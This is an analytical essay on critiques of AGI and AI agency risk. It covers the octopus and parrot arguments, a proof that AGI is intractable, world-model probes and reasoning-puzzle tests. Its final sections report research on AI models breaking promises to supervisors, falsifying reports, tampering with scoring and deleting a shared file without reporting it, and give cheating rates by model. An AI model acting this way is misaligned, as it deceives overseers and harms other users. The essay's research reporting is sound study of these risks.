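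Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues went further in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and scored AI systems by percentage. They defined AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, weighted equally, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and neither earned any marks for storing new long-term memories.

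Their proposal shows that people can define artificial general intelligence precisely enough to apply the definition and dispute the result. It is also open to Bender's objection, since its theory comes from the tradition of intelligence testing that she rejects. Using equal weights and taking a well-educated adult as the standard are both choices about what matters. The total can also mislead. Two systems might both score 60 percent, one because it can't remember the previous day and the other because it can't do mathematics, yet be useful and dangerous in quite different ways.

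Chollet has suggested a measure of AGI that needs no fixed list of abilities. He says we will have AGI when nobody can any longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. He built a benchmark of puzzles based on this idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues remain somewhat sceptical of it because they expect developers and journalists to treat it as one more score to chase.

### A proof that nobody can build it

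In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the boldest of the four claims and offer a mathematical proof of it. They grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they claim that no one can find such a program in practice by machine learning.

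The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has advantages that no real company has. Ingenia can draw perfect examples of what people do in different situations, free of error and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and each behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. Out of the set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set B(s) counts as human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

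P(A(s) is in B(s)) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If two of eight behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin of ε(n), which may be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, because her chance of success only has to meet the same weak condition.

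This could be hard because the number of possible patterns of behaviour grows very quickly as situations take more bits to describe. Three bits can describe 2³ = 8 situations, and if each calls for a yes or a no, there are 2⁸ = 256 complete patterns of behaviour. Five bits give 32 situations and about 4.3 billion patterns. Ten bits give 1,024 situations, and the number of patterns has 309 digits. At 300 bits, which is about 37 typed characters, the situations alone outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could learn human behaviour on that scale by recording the right answer to every case, so Ingenia needs a method that finds a shortcut.

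Van Rooij and colleagues argue that every such method is intractable, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

They prove it by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a set of strings, each paired with a yes or a no, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. This task is based on a problem that Hirahara (2022) proved to be NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

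Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. One could give it the examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If that program clearly beat guessing, the promise would guarantee that a perfect program exists, and if it didn't, the answer would be "chance". The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and every problem in NP along with it. Because Hirahara's result allows for randomness, the proof assumes that no fast method can solve all those problems, even one that tosses coins. Given that assumption, which complexity theorists widely accept, Ingenia has no fast method.

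Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that AGI is inevitable are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in loose tests and fails in strict ones. They argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because anyone who could quickly make and join the parts would have quickly solved the whole problem. Van Rooij and Guest defend the result again in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

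### The structure that the proof ignores

In the main published rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out that the source of the examples changes partway through the argument. The examples come from human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but in the proof they come from the puzzle, which can use any source that a computer can sample quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown that no fast method learns from every source of that kind, but not that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

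In the ten-bit case, suppose the right behaviour is to copy one bit of the situation, and the learner suspects a rule of this sort but doesn't know which bit. The number of conceivable patterns still has 309 digits, but the learner has to consider only ten of those patterns, and ten random examples would single out the right one more than 99 times in 100. Researchers call such a built-in expectation an inductive bias. A learner with the wrong bias would do badly here, and one with no bias would have no basis for predicting the right behaviour in situations it hadn't seen.

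Human behaviour is highly structured. Guerzhoy mentions chess, where the rules exclude most conceivable moves, and natural images, which have a regular hierarchical structure. If one replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for ImageNet photographs", the mathematics is unchanged, yet computers learned to label those photographs well over a decade ago. By the same reasoning, even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because such puzzles are hard in general.

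A defender might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some patterns that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy agrees that no program could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but finds the example uninteresting. Human working memory is small, so people do complicated procedures with pen and paper, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include those intermediate steps. Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's advantages make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because perfect data make the job easier but coping with an arbitrary source may make it harder.

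The objection succeeds, and van Rooij and Guest don't answer it when they restate the theorem. Ingenia's program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin, and van Rooij and colleagues say that real systems fail to do even this. But a language model predicting the next word of a human-written text chooses among tens of thousands of possibilities and does far better than chance. The theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit, so no single test can refute it, nor can it show that today's systems are decoys.

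Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone will build AGI, or that a better proof is impossible. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that the actual patterns of human behaviour are hard to learn, even for a learning method whose biases suit them. Until someone does that, whether machine learning can produce AGI remains an empirical question.

### Whether anyone should pursue it

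Someone can believe AGI is possible and still consider it a bad goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn of a "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck leads a field to adopt aims that lack scientific or social merit. Their examples include OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which rests on economic value, and the race for top benchmark scores. They also note that researchers neglected neural networks for decades, until the approach revived in the 2010s, partly because suitable chips happened to be available. They use this history to argue for variety in research, but it is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that a line of work has no future.

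The last of the six traps is "normalized exclusion". Very few organisations can pay for the computing power that current attempts at AGI need, so they set the goals. Specialists in medicine or education often have only a narrow say in designing systems that companies then promote as replacements for experts. The communities that would live with the results have little say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

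A supporter of AGI could accept the criticisms and ask for a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who prefer that the field pursue many separate goals, reply that this preference conflicts with AGI's appeal as a goal, which comes largely from its promise of one unifying vision. That reply is persuasive to readers who share the preference. They also argue that the term has acquired such cultural weight that even a careful definition would feed hype, but this is a prediction about how people will react, and they offer no test of it.

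Their recommendation doesn't depend on van Rooij's theorem, which adds little support for it. Pursuing AGI wastes money if AGI is impossible, but if it is possible, who gets to decide becomes far more important. Many safety researchers also believe that companies shouldn't be racing to build AGI, because they fear a company will succeed.

### Whether extinction risk depends on AGI

Safety researchers have often used terms as broad as AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, describes superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". But people can argue that AI poses an extinction risk without using such terms. They can name specific abilities instead, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to design a pathogen, deceiving human supervisors, copying itself to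 other machines, or carrying out AI research. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, an early critic of AI, wrote that intelligence is meaningless without "a frame of reference". Each of these abilities provides one, and people can test for it without deciding whether the abilities together count as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for this kind of specificity in research goals, and it is equally useful for describing dangers.

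Some disasters would require more general AI than others. A tool that helped a small group make a lethal virus could be useless at everything else. A system would need broader abilities to escape human control and stay out of it, because it would have to notice people's attempts to stop it and plan around them in circumstances nobody had foreseen. It would also need something like aims, which the critics deny that language models have. Even so, it wouldn't have to pass a sharp threshold of generality, and people can reasonably prepare for the risk without knowing exactly how much generality would be dangerous.

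A system could also be dangerous without resembling a person. Ingenia's task is to imitate human behaviour, and a system that broke into computers in ways no human would think of might fail that task completely. So even a repaired version of the theorem would not rule out most of the dangers on the list.

The critics' arguments are stronger against forecasts. When one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, they may agree about which machines will exist and when, and disagree only about which ones to call AGI. Tests of specific abilities also have a problem with external validity, since a model that answers examination questions about viruses may be little help to someone in a laboratory. A critic can raise that objection to each item on the list. But Price may have conceded too much in thinking that only something as strong as the incoherence of AGI could justify dismissing the risk.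 Even if the idea is hopelessly confused, a critic would still have to show that AI systems won't acquire the particular abilities that could kill people on a huge scale, or that people could stop the systems in time.

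## The argument that language models have no meaning or aims

The critics' argument that language models have no aims starts from how developers build them. A developer collects a huge amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, scores every token that might come next in a passage, and a training program adjusts the numbers so that the actual next token scores higher. After enough adjustments, the model can write. It scores the possible next tokens, a sampling program picks one, usually with some randomness, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call a model trained this way a base model. Companies then train it further on examples of well-followed instructions and with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve. The critics' two best-known arguments date from 2020 and 2021, when this further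 training was at an early stage.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that predicting text can't teach a model what words mean, however much text it gets. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to get across:

M ⊆ E × I.

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pair (e, i) whenever a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding e means working out i. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is outside language. Listeners work out the intent using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in all its uses, and what they know about the situation. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that this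 means tucking a hand inside their coat.

Their argument is best known for a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer and the bear eats A.

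Almost by definition, the octopus never learns M, because it has only ever had the E half of each pair. Bender and Koller's prediction that such an impostor will eventually give itself away is less secure. The islanders had never telegraphed about bears, whereas developers train models on survival guides and hunting forums, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help, because people constantly find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also generalise without understanding, as their own octopus does when it treats messages about mangos and nails as similar to messages about coconuts and rope.

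Bender and Koller also offer a plainer thought experiment, in which a model trains on all the code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and is then asked to run a program. They argue that the model couldn't learn to do this, because the code doesn't show what programs do when they run. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output it should produce. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between symbols and what they stand for. They made a similar allowance for models that learn from photographs as well as text. Their thesis therefore covers only systems that learn from text prediction alone, which makes it narrower than its reputation suggests.

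### The parrot passage

The best-known passage of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) takes its theory from the octopus argument. The paper says that a language model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. It describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". In an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explains that "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the parrot needn't repeat anything verbatim. She now thinks the metaphor is better based on the verb "to parrot" than on the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

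The claim that language models lack communicative intent is the most plausible of the passage's three, at least for a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has nothing of its own to report. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading by an artist and writer who has often defended the 2021 paper, adds that a model writes only when prompted, and that its text carries the intent of the company that built it. According to a footnote in that paper, the test for intent is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. This test is odd, because if a court made a company liable for everything its chatbot wrote, the chatbot's text would pass even though nothing in the machine had changed.

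Whether the text draws on a model of the world is a separate question. Salvaggio allows that a language model may have a model of its own closed world, a compressed picture of how people talk, but says it has no model of the state of the actual world. If a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, the answer reaches it as more text. Bender and colleagues infer from the training data that language models have no world model. But a learner can come to represent things that its data never show directly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It was never shown a zinc ion, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Only examining a model's internal states can show whether something similar happens with language, and researchers have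 since run many experiments of this kind.

Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because an industry now adjusts these systems to please an imagined reader. Prediction alone also gives reason to doubt the claim, because keeping track of what each person in a quarrel believes and wants helps in guessing the next line.

Bender and colleagues justify all three denials by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Taken literally, that is wrong, since much of the internet consists of people sharing their thoughts. Salvaggio defends the claim by arguing that the data preserve people's words but not the intent behind them. He says a dog can go to church but can't be Catholic. His account of the data is fair, but it doesn't show that a system can't infer a speaker's likely intent from the words, as historians do with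 old letters.

### From no meaning to no agency risk

The dangers that Bender and colleagues described in 2021 included biased text, recruitment by extremists and leaks of personal data. Critics later extended the argument to extinction, most openly in Hanna and Bender's *Scientific American* essay, which dismissed the rogue machine as a fantasy because these systems don't understand. The full argument is that training contains only word forms, so a language model has no meanings, therefore has no intentions, and therefore can't pursue aims that nobody wanted. Critics seldom state every step, but readers fill in the missing ones. The journalist Kelsey Piper complains in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that newspapers love to call AI a "stochastic parrot" because, if that were true, people could breezily dismiss warnings that AIs might act against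 human interests.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have mostly disputed the inference that a system trained only on word forms can't learn meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be microscopic, or exist only online. It is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards arrived as a new way to pay, everyone knew at once that the cards could be used to buy stamps. A model can learn these connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. On this view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people who didn't know that water was H₂O had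 only part of the meaning of "water".

Piantadosi and Hill also object that words like "justice" have no visible referent. This only partly addresses Bender and Koller's argument, which defines meaning by intents rather than objects and allows intents about bank accounts and purely hypothetical worlds. Bender and Koller had also already argued that relations among symbols aren't meaning, because those relations leave out what language is for. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as meaning. It hardly matters for judging danger, since a system that has learned how payment, stamps and delivery are related has learned enough to help with postal fraud.

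Mandelkern and Linzen make a different argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same words after reading one mistaken line about Peano. (Kurt Gödel proved it.) The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he has never met him and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. Luke's word refers to Peano because of the history of its use in his community. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". The words in a model's training text also have this kind of history, so the text isn't bare form.

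Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because they leave open whether it belongs to the community in the relevant sense and whether it has the minimal intention, which even a small child has, to use words as others do. They also note that Bender and Koller were asking what a model can learn, not what its words refer to. Even if a model's words did refer, it wouldn't follow that the model has aims. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a system able to refer might still have no intention to assert, persuade or deceive. Specialists also haven't settled whether models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in some non-trivial sense.

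A system that doesn't grasp meaning can still have intentions. The octopus doesn't understand a word of English, yet it is lonely, wants company, cuts a cable and deceives A. It lacks the kind of communicative intentions English speakers have, but it still has aims. A critic can answer that an octopus gets its aims from being an animal, whereas a language model has no life outside its text. That is a good answer for a base model, but whether it holds for other models depends on whether some other part of training can produce goal-seeking. Piantadosi and Hill thought in 2022 that large models probably already did a kind of implicit planning, though less explicit and sophisticated than a person's.

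The last step, from no intentions to no agency risk, is the weakest. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends the related claim that a model can't bear moral responsibility, because its apparent intentionality derives from people and picking tokens at random isn't choosing. All of this could be true of a dangerous system, just as a virus can spread without being morally responsible. Agency risk requires only that a system keep selecting actions that bring about some result, and adjust them when something gets in the way.

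Critics are right, however, that one alarming transcript doesn't establish even this much. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and conceal the trade, and an observer might call it a liar. But it will conceal trades just as often when concealment gains nothing. A poker program is different, because it bluffs when bluffing raises its expected winnings, and Shkolnikov remarks that even old poker programs harmed gamblers. The useful test is whether a system favours a falsehood more when it gains something by it. Shkolnikov adds that a model that passes this test may still be following a strategy from its prompt or its training, like a person reading out a misleading script. That possibility matters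 a good deal for deciding whom to blame and how to repair the system, but much less to the person who has been deceived.

The critics could make a better argument than the one about intentions. A system with no model of the world couldn't plan around people's attempts to stop it, so it would pose little agency risk, whatever one thinks about meaning. If the critics are right that language models lack world models, they can drop the other steps in their argument and keep most of their conclusion. But this is a claim about what is inside particular systems, and neither the octopus thought experiment nor the definition of meaning can settle it.

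### What feedback, images and tools change

Piper shows how different a base model is from a modern chatbot. She asked GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, who was president in 1880, and it continued her sentence with an invented clause about a president who resigned under fire. It also couldn't follow an instruction to answer in verse, because it treated the instruction as text to continue. Instruction training turns a base model into one that answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a reward, such as answers a person approves of or code that passes its tests.

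A reader replied under Piper's column that tuned models still predict the next token, and that almost all their information comes from the base model. The first claim is true of the mechanism, since a tuned model still scores tokens one at a time. But a base model's scores estimate what a person would probably have written next, while after reinforcement learning on programming tasks the scores favour tokens that lead to working code, whether or not anyone would have written them. "Predicting the next word" describes the form of the output in both cases, but little of what training has selected for.

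Images and tools weaken the octopus argument on its own terms. Bender and Koller had conceded that images paired with text could provide grounding, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that word representations learned from text can be mapped onto visual ones. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets the pairs of inputs and outputs that the Java example left out. Piper's coding assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, found a screenshot of a crash on her desktop, read it and repaired the game it had been modifying. In the October 2024 interview, Bender maintained that language models deal only in form. She allowed that there might be some mapping between text and images, but warned that people will overestimate it because they do so much of the sense-making themselves.

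These changes affect aims more than meaning. Salvaggio can reasonably say that a train timetable is still only text to the model, but a model that can book the ticket can affect the world whether or not it understands the timetable. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper, has acknowledged this danger. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), of which she is lead author, describes AI agents as "autonomous goal-directed systems" that take previously undefined actions in new situations. It argues that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build systems able to write and run their own code beyond preset limits. Mitchell and her colleagues reach that conclusion without assuming that the agents understand anything. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) raises the related worry that calling models parrots might weaken demand for regulation.

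### Salvaggio's retreat

Salvaggio himself has stopped using the parrot metaphor for agents. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* (2026) he recalls posting a diagram by an Anthropic employee in which instances of Claude supervise other instances. He had coined "stochastic flocks" for such arrangements, and announced that he was stepping back from the parrot metaphor. People in the industry often stopped listening when they heard "stochastic parrot", and Mitchell had published an essay whose title denied that AI is one. Bender replied that the hostility to the metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny" and asked him to consider the privilege of being able to walk away from it. He agreed with her about the hostility. A week later she criticised the opening sentence of his essay on flocks, "AI technology is advancing", and asked what he meant by "AI" and how he was measuring the advance.

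They disagree less than their tone suggests. Salvaggio doesn't think the models are thinking machines, and his only quibble with the original passage is the phrase "without any reference to meaning", because in media studies a text can have meaning regardless of what produced it. He mainly argues that expert criticism never depended on AI being useless. Groups of models, in his view, can write working code and still produce shoddy software, compound each other's failures and blur who is accountable. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the parrot metaphor but make a similar point. They are concerned with "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", not with whether language models work.

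*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrots", among them that models can't reason, that they have no goals, and that they can't answer for what they say. Critics who lose the argument over one claim can move to another without noticing. Salvaggio, Ray and Guest defend a version that, like Green's argument about hype, doesn't depend on what the models can do, so it can't show that agency risk is a fantasy.

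### Fluent text and absent authors

The 2021 argument's account of how people read has held up best. Readers assume that somebody means what they read, and they form a picture of that person. They do the same with a model's fluent text, even though there is nobody behind the words. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as understanding or intention to a machine, is in this case an error of inference, because fluent prose is no longer good evidence that a person has thought about the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the octopus and the parrot as warnings against that inference.

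Anthropomorphism can also do harm even where the machine is competent. Bender and colleagues describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The more fluent the translation, the fewer clues readers get that something has gone wrong. Bender similarly objects to calling a chatbot's inventions "hallucinations," because the word suggests that the system perceives the world and is usually right about it.

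Human-sounding descriptions can also shift responsibility. In Cybernetic Forests' *A Critical Vocabulary for Artificial Intelligence*, Salvaggio calls the picture of AI without people "the system from nowhere". When the engineers, managers and data workers are left out, the model looks like an oracle or an emerging superintelligence. Luccioni and LaCroix's objection to the word "rogue" concerns this shift in responsibility. It would hold even if models understood every word, because they still couldn't pay damages, lose a licence or go to prison.

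Safety researchers can accept all of this and restate their concern without using words for mental states. They can say that a company trained a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks, and that the model now disables whatever interrupts those tasks, instead of saying that the model wants to avoid shutdown. This wording identifies the company as responsible and still describes a dangerous system.

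## Laboratory tests of understanding and goal-seeking in language models

Bender and Koller's octopus overhears talk about islands that it never sees. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues built a small version of this situation with Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. They trained a language model only on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules, and it learned to continue a game with legal moves. That isn't easy, because whether a move is legal depends on the colours of other discs, and every move changes some of them.

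The model might have memorised which moves tend to follow which, or it might have been keeping track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate program that reads the numbers inside the model partway through a game and predicts what is on each square. The probe worked, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to discovering that an eavesdropper who keeps calling out legal moves has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the game. But a probe can pick up information that a model stores and never uses. The researchers therefore changed the internal numbers to match a slightly different board, and in certain situations the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

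In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player to move, and that simple arithmetic on this record can control its moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy.

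These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can't learn to represent what the sequences are about. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a list of Othello moves determines the board position exactly, while text about the real world is incomplete and often false. Salvaggio's distinction between a model of a closed world and a model of the real world still holds.

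In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used the same technique of altering a model's internal state on a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Internal features associated with "rabbit" were active before the model produced the first word of the second line, and the line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So an internal state about a later word was shaping the words before it. This is planning over a single line of verse, and it gives no reason to think the model cares about what it describes, but it doesn't fit the description of a program "haphazardly stitching together" sequences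 of words.

### Orbits without gravity

The best experimental support for the critics comes from physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions accurately even in solar systems absent from its training data. Johannes Kepler could make such predictions in the seventeenth century by treating orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

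To test whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that already contained Newton's law should have needed very few examples to predict the forces well. This network predicted them badly, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which part of the data they used.

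Their general method is to retrain a network on many small invented datasets in which the right answer depends only on the underlying state of the world, such as the position on a board. They then compare its predictions for pairs of inputs and calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A network that always answers "yes" scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a good result requires a high score on both. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This qualifies the earlier findings. The editing experiments show that the network uses its record of the board for the task it was trained on, but it doesn't readily apply that record to a new task.

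Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up of the orbit test for Vafa and colleagues' result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires knowing distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how far back the network could look. The network fitted ellipses when it could look far back, and developed internal representations of Newtonian forces when it could see only a short history.

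Prediction can therefore lead a network to the law, but Liu and colleagues shortened the history because they already knew that the last two positions determine the next. Nobody can give a model that kind of help for every subject in its training text. Vafa's main lesson holds up: accurate predictions are weak evidence that a system has the right picture of what it predicts. But the critics can't conclude from this that language models have no world model at all.

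### The Tower of Hanoi

Other experiments tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave these models puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models could solve small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less as the puzzles became too hard, although they had not reached their length limit.

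Many readers took this as proof that the reasoning was fake. One objection was that long solutions didn't fit into the space available, but Shojaee and colleagues answered that the 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily and that the first mistake typically came at about move 40. Early mistakes don't show that a model has no plan, however. A solver that understood the method perfectly but slipped on one move in forty would make all 255 moves correctly in only about one of 600 attempts.

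*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests of a simple alternative, in which several of the same models were asked to write a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They did so with very high accuracy. A critic can reply that programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, so a model could reproduce one from memory. The comment also points out that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, since each move in this puzzle follows almost automatically from the last.

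Apple's other puzzles included River Crossing, in which a small boat has to carry people across a river with limits on who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that some versions had no solution, so the models' failure on those shows nothing about their ability. But the study found that the models still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

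The tests still show that models from early 2025 had a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand. It would be a mistake to treat eight disks as the limit of what such systems can work out, particularly now that their successors have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Pleasing the grader

The experiments on aims must account for a point the critics often raise, that the same output can have many causes. In much reinforcement learning, an automatic grader determines which outputs earn a reward. A model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

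Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other set the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

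R(grader prefers f, leadership prefers the opposite) − R(leadership prefers f, grader prefers the opposite),

where R is the share of answers with feature f. If the result is positive, the grader's supposed taste has more influence than the leadership's.

They did this with four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a single training run without safety training. They also tested users' preferences and, as a control, an invented European law about coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew from the early versions to the late ones. The balance among users, leadership and European law changed much less, so the late versions hadn't just become more responsive to everybody.

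In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading in documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time after reading the reverse. The figures for the early version were 40 and 24 percent. Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. A second scenario, about falsified reports, produced the same pattern.

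This is the kind of evidence that Shkolnikov asked for when he compared a coin-tossing program with one that bluffs at poker. The late version produced a falsehood far more often when the documents made doing so advantageous. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the growth was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. OpenAI also never released these versions, so the figures don't show how often a product in use would break a commitment.

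### Who cheats, and how often

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 released models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the task implies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

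| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

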